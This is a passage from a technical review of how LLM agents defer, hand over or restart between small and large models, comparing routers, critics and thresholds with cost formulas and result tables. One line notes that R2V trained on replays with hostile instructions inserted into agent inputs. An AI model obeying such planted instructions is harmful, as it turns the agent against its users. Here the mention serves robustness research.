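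Changing the label from failure to the value of handing over cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The advantage, which is the value of handing over minus the value of continuing, did slightly worse as a label because it can be the same whether the agent should stop or continue. It is −0.05 in the locked-account run, where the agent should stop. It is also −0.05 in a run that is going well, where the agent should continue because continuing is worth 0.90 and handing over 0.85.

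The failure score did badly because it mixed recoverable runs with lost ones. Among points with a score above 0.7, handing over was the best option for 46% and stopping for 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together across the whole range of scores. As the argument predicts, recalibration reduced the calibration error of the models' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318.

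### The same comparison with a real large model

The planner is an unusually good helper, so Zhang and colleagues also tested handovers to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks. After each step, the policy could continue, hand over the rest of the run or stop. The table adds selective risk, calculated from their results for the runs the policy didn't stop.

| Policy | Handed over | Stopped | Succeeded | Selective risk | Average utility |
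|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 0% | 24% | 76% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 0% | 40% | 60% | −0.39 |
| Use the failure score | 48% | 27% | 37% | 49% | −0.15 |
| Use predicted values | 35% | 28% | 45% | 37% | 0.02 |

The policy trained on the results of each option handed over fewer runs than the policy based on the failure score and completed more tasks. The two policies stopped almost equally often, so the improvement didn't come from attempting fewer tasks. It may have come from better choices about which runs to stop, which to hand over, or both, and the experiment can't separate these. Handing over every run did worse than handing over about a third of them, probably because GPT-5.4 failed some tasks that the small model would have finished.

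Stopping every run at the first decision, without attempting the task, would have given a utility of −0.01. The best policy scored only 0.03 higher, partly because the small models were weak and the scoring subtracted as much for a failure as it added for a success.

The advantage of predicting values also varied a lot between tasks. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the helper took three correct actions and then returned control to the small model, which is closer to deferring than to handing over. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On two reasoning benchmarks, the intervention was only a second attempt by the same model. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA difference could be due to chance. When the researchers used an intervention that always gave the right answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to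 0.127 but hardly changed on HotpotQA. The weak second attempt therefore seems to have limited the gain on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the failure score may already have included most of the information needed for the decision.

All the training data came from environments that a researcher can rewind. A shop can rewind a test copy of its database, but it can't undo an interaction with a live customer or a completed bank transfer. Running both continuations took about twice as long as running one. In a separate ALFWorld test with four options, running only the quarter of the extra branches where the predictions were least certain kept 92% of the improvement.

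### Rescued runs and disrupted runs

An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a small model (0.6 billion parameters) trained to predict whether an agent would fail. On new tasks from its training benchmarks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning to the context. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

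They tried both methods with and without recalibrating the critic, on 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks (which require web searches and other tools) and 202 ALFWorld tasks. The table gives the best and worst of the four variants.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
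| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

The critic never improved success on the first two benchmarks, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by at least 25 points on each. It helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway, but only Qwen's 2.8-point gain was statistically significant.

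A simple balance explains the pattern. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Consider an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with an intervention that rescues 20% of failures and disrupts 6% of successes. In 1,000 runs, it rescues 40 of the 200 failures and spoils 48 of the 800 successes, so the agent completes eight fewer tasks. The intervention would start to help only if the agent failed more than 0.06/0.26, or 23%, of the time. A disruption rate that looks small can outweigh a much larger rescue rate because it applies to far more runs.

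On HotpotQA, the disruption came from interrupting agents that were about to answer correctly in their first step or two. In one run, the agent immediately identified the *Roseanne* actor who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent began searching, the critic objected again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax-M2.1's HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

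A better critic would have had limited value. Intervening only in HotpotQA runs that were going to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points, and always picking the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. The same monitor can help more with a different remedy. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) stopped coding runs that a monitor predicted would fail. Restarting from scratch left success almost unchanged, at 66.8% compared with 66.6%, but the paper's own restart method raised it to 71.8%. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes that method as keeping the abandoned run's code edits.

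### Critic feedback and a change of model

Vasudev and colleagues used a critic to flag possible errors to the agent, which then had to find a better action using the same model. A large model has abilities that the small one lacks, so deferring to it should give a higher rescue rate.

The available comparisons support this. When the critic's system intervened at a random 20% of steps on HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B's success fell from 57% to 48%. When ReDAct deferred random steps to GPT-5.2 on ALFWorld, success rose by 8.7 points, though the two tests used different benchmarks and agents. In Zhang and colleagues' test, handing every run to GPT-5.4 raised success from 24% to 40%. GPT-5.4 must therefore have rescued at least 21% of the small model's failures, or 37% if it disrupted half of the small model's successes. In Vasudev and colleagues' ALFWorld pilot, the critic rescued about 12% of failures.

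The same balance applies to any intervention, so switching models can also do more harm than good. The large model may be worse on some tasks, or only slightly better, and it has to work from a context that another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that switching models for the last turn of a conversation changes performance by an amount that depends on both models. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that the value of continuing another model's run depends on the direction of the switch. The critic study's warning about strong agents therefore applies to switching models too, although the rates it measured do not.

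Those rates didn't transfer well even between its own benchmarks. Pooled over HotpotQA and GAIA, the critic rescued 12% of MiniMax-M2.1's failures and disrupted 35% of its successes. These figures imply a loss of 18 points on HotpotQA and 10 on GAIA, but the measured losses were at least 25 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA.

Deferral also has to improve the chance of success enough to justify its cost. At the earlier prices, a handover that takes ten large-model calls must raise that chance by at least 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for a single call.

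### How long to wait

An agent that is unsure at step 5 can defer now or take another step and see what happens. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which each delay has a cost but may bring useful evidence. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works it out for a small model that can pass its task to a large one at any moment. Let b be the current probability that the small model will succeed, q the large model's probability, γ the cost of escalating, κ the cost of each small-model step, L the cost of an error and n the number of steps left. If the agent had to choose now between escalating and finishing alone, it should escalate when

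b < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

This is the earlier deferral rule with the small model's remaining costs added. If q is 95%, escalating costs $0.30, an error costs $20 and the small model has ten steps left at 1 cent each, the threshold is 94%.

The agent can also delay the decision. Suppose b is 50%, and the next step is a database lookup that is equally likely to raise it to 98% or lower it to 2%. Escalating immediately costs $1.30, as before, and the lookup costs 1 cent. After the lookup, the agent finishes alone half the time, at an expected cost of $0.40, and escalates the other half, for $1.30. Ignoring the remaining small-model calls, waiting costs $0.86 on average, so the agent should do the lookup first, even though its confidence is far below 94%. The full solution is calculated backwards from the last step. At each step, the agent compares the cost of escalating with the cost of one more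 step plus the expected cost of acting optimally afterwards.

In Shaikh's simulation, the small model was right 60% of the time and the large one 90%, and the agent received a noisy signal with each of 40 tokens. The rule that ignored the value of waiting escalated 68% of cases, most of them after the first token, and reached 93.4% accuracy. Optimal stopping escalated 40% and reached 96.0% at a lower cost. Both accuracies exceed the large model's only because the simulation made the large model equally reliable on easy and hard cases. Shaikh's test with real models used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how well the full optimal-stopping solution works in practice.

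The calculation also assumes that the large model's chance of success stays the same however long the agent waits. But an agent that acts on the world may make a mistake that can't be undone. Suppose the next step in the example above is an irreversible change to the order instead of a lookup. If the agent gets it wrong, the large model has to continue from that mistake. Leaving aside abstention, which wouldn't undo the change either, waiting is worthwhile only if the large model would still succeed at least 91% of the time after the mistake. An agent can therefore wait through steps that only read information, but it should decide whether to defer before any step that it can't reverse.

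Reading can still send a run in the wrong direction. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent many times from points in 47 of its own failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. The step with the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually before the agent had edited any code. Most of these steps were reads, after which the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the bug. The point of no return, from which the chance of success stayed below 15%, came a median of six steps later. In 30 of the 47 runs, though, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps. These figures are for the same agent continuing the run, and a large model might rescue a run well after that point.

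Restarting at the best measured moment would have raised expected success from 44% to 57% on the affected tasks, assuming the policy did not restart successful runs. Finding that moment took an average of 331 continuations per run. When four language models read the transcripts and marked the first mistake, restarting at their marks lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points.

A deployed agent has only the transcript to judge from, and early transcripts may contain little evidence about which attempts will fail. Srinivasan and colleagues studied 147,002 recorded coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors could rank easy tasks above hard ones to some extent, but did no better than chance at ranking attempts at the same task (AUROC about 0.50). On the main set of runs, this AUROC reached only 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, by which point 77% of the runs had ended. They then simulated restarts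 under a shared token limit. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the run continue succeeded more often and cost less than restarting, because restarts lost more successes than the new attempts added.

Restarting with the same model leaves the task just as hard, so deciding to restart requires evidence about the particular attempt. Deferral can also benefit from knowing that a task is hard, if the large model is better at hard tasks. But if a score measures only task difficulty, a router could have chosen a model on that basis before the small model used its first 20,000 tokens.

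Counting late warnings can also make a monitor look more useful than it is, because failure is easiest to detect when it can no longer be prevented. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot control models, addresses this by restoring saved states and running four new attempts from each. It scores warnings only up to the last point from which an attempt still succeeded.

### A pilot

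Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In their own 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the agent failed 89% of the time. The estimated rescue rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so the intervention should help if more than 82% of runs fail. The full test confirmed this. But an 11% success rate on 50 tasks is only five or six successes, so the disruption rate was a rough estimate even if each task was run several times.

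Comparing one run of each kind has another weakness. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and the intervention does nothing. Repeating the tasks would appear to rescue 80% of the failures and disrupt 20% of the successes, purely by chance. The two effects cancel in the net change, but neither rate means anything by itself. Branching from saved points gives a cleaner comparison, and an operator can combine the two methods:

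1. Run the small model alone on about 100 typical tasks in a test environment, with simulated customers and payments. Save the state before each step, and check that a replay reproduces the recorded results. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 74% of their coding runs.
2. In each run, mark the first point at which the threshold would trigger deferral, and one other point at random. The random points show whether the threshold misses runs that the large model could have improved.
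3. From each point, let the small model continue, and separately let the large model take the step or the rest of the run, whichever the operator plans to use. Keep the same limit on remaining steps. Repeat each branch several times if the budget allows. With eight attempts, a success rate near 50% still has a standard error of 18 points.
4. Price the results, including the calls and the cost of abstaining, and compare the averages separately for each recognisable kind of case.
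5. Test the resulting policy on new tasks, with deferral switched on and off, because deferring changes the later states of a run.

The fourth step can change the decision. Suppose the threshold triggers at 60 points in the refund agent's runs, 36 involving a difficult calculation and 24 an ambiguous customer request. The small model is right half the time on both. The large model is right 95% of the time on the calculations and half the time on the ambiguous requests. At the earlier prices, continuing costs $10 per case on average, deferring every case costs $4.90 and abstaining on every case costs $2. An operator looking only at these averages would always abstain, but deferring the calculations and asking about the ambiguous requests lowers the average to $1.58.

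The last step needs the most tasks. If deferral rescues eight of 100 tasks and disrupts five, the net gain is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6, so the true effect could easily be a loss. Distinguishing the gain from zero would take about 570 tasks with the same proportions. A loss as large as MiniMax-M2.1's would be obvious within the first 100 tasks.

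## Training a router

Setting a threshold on one confidence score takes little data. ReDAct set its threshold from 100 recorded runs, without labels showing which steps were right. A trained router can combine many signals, such as recent tool errors and the number of steps taken, and can learn where the small model tends to be confident and wrong. But it needs labelled runs, and new ones whenever the operator changes the small model.

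### How much a router could gain

Before paying for the training data, an operator can calculate the best any router could do. Suppose both models attempt the same 200 refund requests. Both complete 104 of them, only the large model completes 40, only the small model completes 8, and neither completes 48. The small model alone completes 56% and the large one 72%. A perfect router would complete 76% while sending 20% of the requests to the large model. If a confidence threshold already completes 70% while sending 30%, training a router can add at most six points and save at most a third of the calls to the large model.

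The small model often solves very few tasks that the stronger model fails. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used public results from three software-repair benchmarks to test several kinds of learned router. The strongest model had also solved 94%, 91% and 77% of the tasks that weaker models solved, and no router reliably beat using the strongest model for everything. On such tasks, a router can save money but will rarely solve more than the strongest model alone.

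Even the cost saving may not require a router. In NS and colleagues' system, a small search model explores the code and writes notes, then a trained router picks one of four models to make the repair. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks at about a fifth of the cost per solved task of Claude Opus 4.6 alone, which solved 158. But the router sent 263 of the 266 tasks to the cheapest model, and sending all 266 to that model, with the same notes, also solved 159. The best argument for the router is that the operator couldn't have known beforehand that the cheapest model would be enough.

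Training a router also helps little when the two models are close in ability. Younesi tested small models of several sizes on 52 single tool calls, where the large model was right 92.3% of the time. When the small model alone was right 67.3% of the time, learned gates set to escalate about half the calls raised accuracy to 84.6% and 88.5%. When the small model alone was right 88.5% of the time, a learned gate reached 90.4% and random escalation reached 90.8%.

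### Deciding after a few turns

A bug report may describe a typo or a fault spread across several modules, and the text often doesn't show which. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, July 2026) proposed letting the small model work for a few turns before choosing whether to switch to a stronger one. A language model with 7 billion parameters reads the report and those turns, and a small classifier attached to it, called a value head, predicts whether the small model will solve the task. Each training run was labeled by whether the small model's finished repair passed the tests. There were about 1,700 runs on artificial bugs and 400 on real ones from SWE-bench Verified.

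Let r₁ be the predicted chance that the small model succeeds, given its first K turns, and r₂ the large model's chance, given only the report. A full run costs c₁ with the small model and c₂ with the large one, each small-model turn costs c, and λ converts dollars into probability of success. The system continues with the small model when

r₁ − λ(c₁ − Kc) ≥ r₂ − λc₂.

The term Kc appears because the first K turns are already paid for. In the paper's data, an average run cost about $0.03 with GPT-5 mini and $0.78 with Gemini 3 Pro. If a solved task is worth $5, then λ is 0.2. If r₂ is 70%, the system should then escalate when r₁ is below about 55%.

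In the experiments, however, Son and colleagues treated r₂ as a constant and tuned a single threshold on r₁. The router therefore still relies only on the small model's chance of success, though it uses a learned score, and can't separate tasks that only the large model would solve from tasks that neither model can solve. When a task is escalated, the large model starts again from the report.

### What the theorem leaves out

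Son and colleagues prove that the extra turns can't make an optimal choice worse. Let U₁ and U₂ be the payoffs of the two models after costs, and let Z be whatever the router can see. The best achievable average payoff is

V(Z) = E[max{E[U₁ | Z], E[U₂ | Z]}].

If S is the report plus the first few turns and Q is the report alone, then V(S) ≥ V(Q). The proof uses the identity max{a, b} = ½(a + b + |a − b|). The average of a + b doesn't depend on the router's input, so only the size of the expected gap between the models matters. With less information, the router averages that gap over more cases. Positive and negative gaps can then cancel, which can reduce the average absolute gap but never increase it.

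Suppose two equally common bugs produce the same report, and the small model is better than the large one by 0.2 on the first bug and worse by 0.4 on the second. A router that is given only the report goes by the average gap of −0.1 and always picks the large model. A router that can tell the bugs apart picks the small model for the first bug, which gains 0.2 on half the tasks, or 0.1 on average.

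The turns help only if they can change the decision. The paper claims that the gain is strictly positive whenever the turns carry new information about the gap, which is too strong. If the gap were −0.1 for one bug and −0.3 for the other, the turns would reveal which was which, but the large model would be the right choice for both.

The theorem also leaves out the cost of exploring, because the payoffs are the same on both sides of the inequality. Whenever the system escalates a task, the first turns are wasted. This hardly matters with GPT-5 mini, since even a complete run costs 4% as much as one with Gemini. If the small model were a third of the large one's price, each turn would need to provide much more information to justify its cost.

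More seriously, the theorem leaves out estimation error. It assumes that the router knows the true expected payoffs, but a value head has to learn them from a limited number of runs, and more text gives it more accidental patterns to learn. The results suggest that this happens. The table gives Route-AUC, the area under the curve of tasks solved against cost, with both axes scaled from 0 for the small model alone to 1 for the large one. Random routing gives a straight line, so its Route-AUC is 0.5. (The paper gives 0, which doesn't fit its own definition.) The embedding routers use a numerical summary of the report.

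| Test tasks and small model | Best embedding router | Value head, report only | Value head, after 1 to 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.694–0.709 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.476 | 0.627 | 0.718–0.780 |
| SWE-Smith, GPT-5 mini | 0.604 | 0.626 | 0.482–0.547 |
| SWE-Smith, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.547–0.571 |

The extra turns helped on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Smith, the collection of artificial bugs, they made GPT-5 mini's router worse and left DeepSeek's about the same. The SWE-Smith test used repositories absent from the training data, while the SWE-bench tasks very likely came from the same repositories as the 400 training tasks. The value head may therefore have learned something specific to the training repositories.

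Even the SWE-bench gains are small in absolute terms. If the 100 test tasks resemble the full set of 500, Gemini solves only about 8 more of them than DeepSeek and 15 more than GPT-5 mini. So the Route-AUC improvements of 0.15 and 0.14 amount to one or two extra solved tasks, averaged over the curve. The value head's AUROC for predicting success on these tasks didn't improve. For DeepSeek, it was 0.620 from the report alone and about 0.60 after the extra turns.

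Collecting data for the GPT-5 mini router cost about $90 for the small-model runs and about $120 for Gemini's validation runs, not counting the compute for training. Each task kept away from Gemini saves about $0.75, so fewer than 300 such tasks would cover the cost of the runs. But the router should be compared with a threshold, which would have kept many of the same tasks away from Gemini at no cost.

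### Choosing a model at every step

A router can also choose between a small and a large model before each step of a run. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, February 2026) trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to make this choice from the run's recent history. Under a soft budget, the router maximises the average of success minus λ times the run's total cost. Under a hard budget, it maximises success while keeping the cost of every run below a fixed limit, such as five large-model calls.

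Training has to keep the router from learning to choose the small model every time. In the reinforcement learning method that Zhang and colleagues started from, the router makes several attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard task fail, and the penalty for cost ranges from 0 to 0.3. The average score is then about −0.15, so training reinforces the cheaper failures. Over many hard tasks, this teaches the router to avoid the large model. The router then seldom succeeds at hard tasks, which leaves training with few successes to reinforce.

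To counter this, the researchers ran each model alone five times on every training task. They called a task easy if the small model succeeded at least four times, intractable if the large model always failed, and hard otherwise. For easy and intractable tasks, the router learns to copy a run that uses only the small model. For hard tasks, the researchers made 20 runs with a rising share of large-model steps, and the router learns to copy the cheapest successful one.

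Reinforcement learning then starts from this router. A success scores 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 on hard tasks, minus λ times the cost. The cost is scaled from 0 for the cheaper of the two fixed policies to 1 for the more expensive one. This scaling is needed because the small model sometimes loops without making progress until the run ends, which makes it cost more than the large one. An attempt is now reinforced only if it scores higher than both the group's average and the stored example. With λ = 0.3 and a scaled cost of 0.4, a stored success on a hard task scores 1.5 − 0.12 = 1.38, so none of the eight failures is reinforced.

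In ALFWorld, the trained router completed over 63% of tasks at $0.125 each, matching the large model's success rate for less money. Its advantage was less clear under hard budgets. The table gives success rates with GPT-4.1 mini as the small model and GPT-4.1 as the large one. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated shopping, email and other apps.

| Policy | ALFWorld, 5 large calls | ALFWorld, 15 large calls | AppWorld, 5 large calls | AppWorld, 15 large calls |
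|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 40.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Large model until the budget runs out | 49.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 56.5% | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| Trained router, small λ | 48.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Trained router, large λ | 54.2% | 55.5% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Large model throughout, about 20 calls | 63.5% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

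The method in the second row needs no training, yet it beats the trained router in some columns when λ doesn't suit the budget. A small λ makes the router use up a tight budget too early, and a large one leaves part of a generous budget unused. With the better λ in each column, the router leads by about five points in ALFWorld, and in AppWorld by five points in the first column and one in the second. The test sets had only 200 and 168 tasks, so the one-point lead is too small to be meaningful.

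The prompt stated how many calls remained, but the router was not trained with that information. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) includes the remaining budget as an input during training, but for teams of agents answering questions rather than one agent acting in steps.

The training examples are also flawed, because the cheapest success among 20 random runs may have been lucky, and its large-model calls may not have come at the steps that mattered. The router also can't abstain. It spent 26% of its budget on intractable tasks, roughly their share of the data. An agent that recognised those tasks could have stopped and saved much of that money.

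### Asking for help at a single step

*R2V Agent* and Younesi's STEPGATE use the small model's proposed action in their routing decisions, which gives them more information. They differ mainly in what their training labels mean.

In R2V, the small model proposes five actions at each step, and a verifier made of hand-written checks scores them. A small neural network then estimates the risk of failure from 15 features, including token entropy, the verifier's scores, agreement among the proposals and the step number. To train this network, R2V labels every step of a run 1 if the small model eventually failed, even steps before anything went wrong. STEPGATE instead labels each step by whether the proposed action itself was wrong, which is more precise but ignores the agent's chance of recovering later.

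Neither label records whether the large model would have done better, whereas the training that sharply cut regret in ALFWorld used intervention outcomes. As a result, R2V sets its threshold as if the large model always succeeded. It defers when the estimated risk is above (c_large − c_small)/κ, where κ is the penalty for leaving a failing run to the small model. There is no penalty for failures after deferral. With calls at 10 cents and 1 cent and κ at $1, the threshold is 9%. On a run that neither model can save, such as the refund request from a locked account, R2V would keep paying for the large model until the budget ran out.

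R2V's distinctive feature is its training on damaged observations. The researchers replayed each recorded run five times with some combination of four kinds of damage:

- tool failures, such as HTTP errors, out-of-date results and truncated output
- missing or reordered lines in logs
- hostile instructions inserted into the text that the agent reads
- distractions, such as plausible but wrong code and misleading error messages

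Command-line runs had only the first two. The small model trains on these replays before the router does, with a penalty for acting differently on two damaged versions of the same situation. The router then learns from the failures that remain. Its loss includes a squared error, which rewards calibrated risk estimates, and a limit on conditional value at risk, here the average loss in the worst 20% of replays.

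The table gives success rates averaged over four small models. The number after each slash is the share of steps deferred. All the tests used damaged observations.

| Policy | HumanEval+ (programming) | ALFWorld | TerminalBench (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 91.9% / 0% | 64.6% / 0% | 81.1% / 0% |
| Entropy threshold | 92.9% / 0.8% | 64.6% / 0% | 87.4% / 4.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 97.4% / 26.6% | 98.4% / 99.9% | 95.0% / 66.0% |
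| R2V | 94.3% / 0.6% | 98.2% / 41.7% | 93.3% / 33.9% |
| Large model alone | 98.8% / 100% | 98.7% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% |

The router's decisive win in the ALFWorld column is weak evidence that routers beat thresholds, because the entropy threshold there was so high that it never triggered. A threshold set from a call budget, as in ReDAct, would have deferred some steps. With every feature except the log-probabilities hidden, one small model's router still reached 96.5% in ALFWorld, though it deferred 64% of steps.

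The success rates are also indirect measurements. The final evaluation took under a minute on an ordinary processor, so it must have used recorded runs rather than new calls to the large model, and can't have measured how well the small model continues after the large model has taken a step. TerminalBench had only about 14 test tasks and HumanEval+ about 25, each replayed several times.

The limit on the worst cases seems to have mainly controlled how often the system defers. Tightening it from its usual setting raised deferrals from 27% to 57% of steps but raised success by only 0.3 points. Varying the share of replays counted as the worst between 5% and 50% made little difference to either figure. The tests used the same kinds of damage as the training, so they don't show how well the router handles unfamiliar kinds.

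R2V can also work when the small model's provider hides token probabilities, which are needed to compute the entropy features. Replacing those features with the spread of the verifier's scores lowered success on TerminalBench from 93.3% to 92.8%, while removing them without a replacement lowered it to 90.9%.

STEPGATE needs far less data. On single tool calls, at most 48 tasks were available to fit and calibrate its gate. The gate is a logistic regression on token uncertainty, the structure of the call, agreement between samples and the risk of the action. STEPGATE draws extra samples only when the first estimate is ambiguous. Token uncertainty alone ranked failures barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.565, while all the features together reached 0.829. Removing the risk features raised the AUROC to 0.886, which suggests that 48 tasks were too few to determine which features the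 gate should use.

A simple threshold did almost as well as the trained gate on longer tasks. Younesi also tried escalating whenever five sampled proposals disagreed too much. This rule completed 66% of the 100 office tasks and escalated 38% of actions, while STEPGATE completed 69% and escalated 30%. The three-point difference in completion has a 95% interval from −5 to 11. STEPGATE's clearer benefits were that it made fewer large-model calls and didn't need five samples at every step.

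### Choosing a repair after a failed test

A failed test shows that a coding agent's answer is wrong and often gives a hint about why. After such a failure, *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) chooses among three actions. The small model can reflect (repair its code using the error message) or replan (start again with a new approach), or the system can escalate to the large model.

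The researchers tried all three actions on each failure in their training data and labelled the failure with the cheapest action that worked. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict that label from the problem, the test verdict, the error output and tags for the problem's source, difficulty and type. The router gives each action a score s and chooses the one with the highest s − λ × cost. The table gives results on 360 failures, with GPT-5.4 nano as the small model and GPT-5.4 as the large one.

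| Policy | Repaired | Cost per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always reflect | 27.5% | $1.24 |
| Always replan | 45.3% | $1.59 |
| Always escalate | 68.6% | $7.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an untrained router | 45.3% | $6.67 |
| Trained router, with a cost penalty | 71.7% | $2.56 |
| Trained router, no cost penalty | 81.7% | $5.51 |

The router can beat always escalating because the small model repaired some failures that the large model didn't, and these made up 28% of all failures. A cascade that used one threshold to choose between the small and large models repaired 63.6% of failures at about the same cost as the $2.56 setting. Asking a strong model to choose worked less well than training a router.

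These figures need some caution because, in a separate comparison of training recipes, what appears to be the same router repaired only 70.0% of the same test set, hardly more than always escalating. The tags for difficulty and problem type also helped noticeably in that comparison, but most real tasks don't have them.

The test set also seems unusually favourable. The first attempt failed on about half of the 27,300 original problems, and in roughly 60% of those failures none of the three actions worked. The researchers dropped these cases from training, and the test set appears to contain few or none of them. If so, repairing 82% of the test set is equivalent to repairing about a third of ordinary failures. The router cannot give up, so it would also spend money on the failures it couldn't repair.

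The comparison omits a simpler policy. Since the tests are available, the agent could always replan first, rerun the tests, and escalate only if the new code fails. Based on the table, this would cost about $1.59 + 0.547 × $7.22 = $5.54 per 1,000 failures. It would repair nearly 90% of them, because replanning fixes about 45% and another 45% can be repaired only by escalating. This policy needs no training data, but it means paying for two attempts when neither works. A router that predicts the best repair is most useful when checking an attempt is slow or expensive.

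### A guarantee on cost

He and colleagues set λ with conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. Here the loss is the cost of the chosen action. Raising λ never makes the router choose a more expensive action for the same failure, so the average cost can only fall. The method takes n calibration failures, computes the average cost Ĉ(λ) for each candidate λ, and picks the smallest λ for which

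(nĈ(λ) + c_max)/(n + 1) ≤ B,

where B is the budget per failure and c_max is the highest possible cost of one action. Adding c_max allows for the worst possible next case. With 360 calibration failures, a budget of 0.3 cents and a maximum of 5 cents, the average cost on the calibration set has to be at most 0.287 cents. The operator can change the budget later without retraining, by looking up a different λ.

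The expected cost of the next failure is then at most B, if that failure is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This expectation averages over possible calibration sets as well as future failures, so a particular calibration set can produce a λ whose average cost exceeds B, and a single failure can cost more than B. If the calibration set excludes failures that no action can repair, the guarantee doesn't cover a normal mix of failures, where the router may escalate more often.

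The budget guarantee doesn't cover how many tasks get solved. Always reflecting, for example, would meet any budget above $1.24 per 1,000 failures but leave nearly three quarters of those failures unrepaired. More spending doesn't always help either. On two of the four difficulty levels in one collection of programming problems, the router repaired fewer failures when its cost penalty was set to zero than it did at cheaper settings. An operator who needs a minimum success rate has to test for it separately, for instance with Learn-Then-Test.

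### Comparing the designs

| Design | Input | Label | Training | Choices | Small and large models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Router, Son and colleagues | Report and 1–4 turns | Small model's run succeeds | Supervised | Continue, or restart with the large model | GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.2; Gemini 3 Pro |
| Budget-aware routing, Zhang and colleagues | Recent history | Cheapest successful run, then success minus cost | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Small or large model at each step | GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4.1 |
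| *R2V Agent* | 15 features of the step | Small model's run fails | Supervised, with a limit on the worst cases | Small or large model at each step | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma; mainly Gemini 3 Flash |
| STEPGATE, Younesi | Features of the proposed action | Proposed action is wrong | Logistic regression | Execute, retry, escalate or abstain | Qwen2.5 for both |
| CodeRescue, He and colleagues | Problem, verdict and error output | Cheapest repair that works | Supervised, then cost calibration | Reflect, replan or escalate | GPT-5.4 nano; GPT-5.4 |

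Newer models have superseded every model in the last column. The GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 results are the most dated, and the CodeRescue results are the least dated. The success rates and savings are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the weaknesses in the labels don't depend on the model.

New models also make a router's training data out of date, because the labels record what one small model could do. Labels may not carry over to new tasks either. When NS and colleagues collected 100 fresh bugs to calibrate their router, GPT-5.2 solved more of them than any other model working alone, but on the 266 benchmark tasks Claude Opus 4.6 beat it by seven points.

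A threshold is enough when the two models are close in ability, when the large model is about equally reliable on every case, or when the models change too often to justify new labels. It also makes sense for a few hundred tasks a month, where even a good router may save less than its data costs. If the threshold misses many failures that the large model could fix, a logistic regression is a reasonable next attempt because it needs only a few dozen labelled steps. Training a language model as a router makes sense only for an operator with thousands of similar tasks, and the training data should then include results from both models.

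## Handing a run to the large model

A small model leaves two kinds of work behind when it hands over a run. It has changed things in the world, such as files or database records, and it has produced a history of reasoning, tool calls and results. An operator can give the large model:

- the full history, which it continues as if it had written it
- a summary of the history, which either model can write
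- only the changes, with a note that another agent has worked on the task
- nothing, so that it restarts from the original request after the system undoes the changes

### What each option costs

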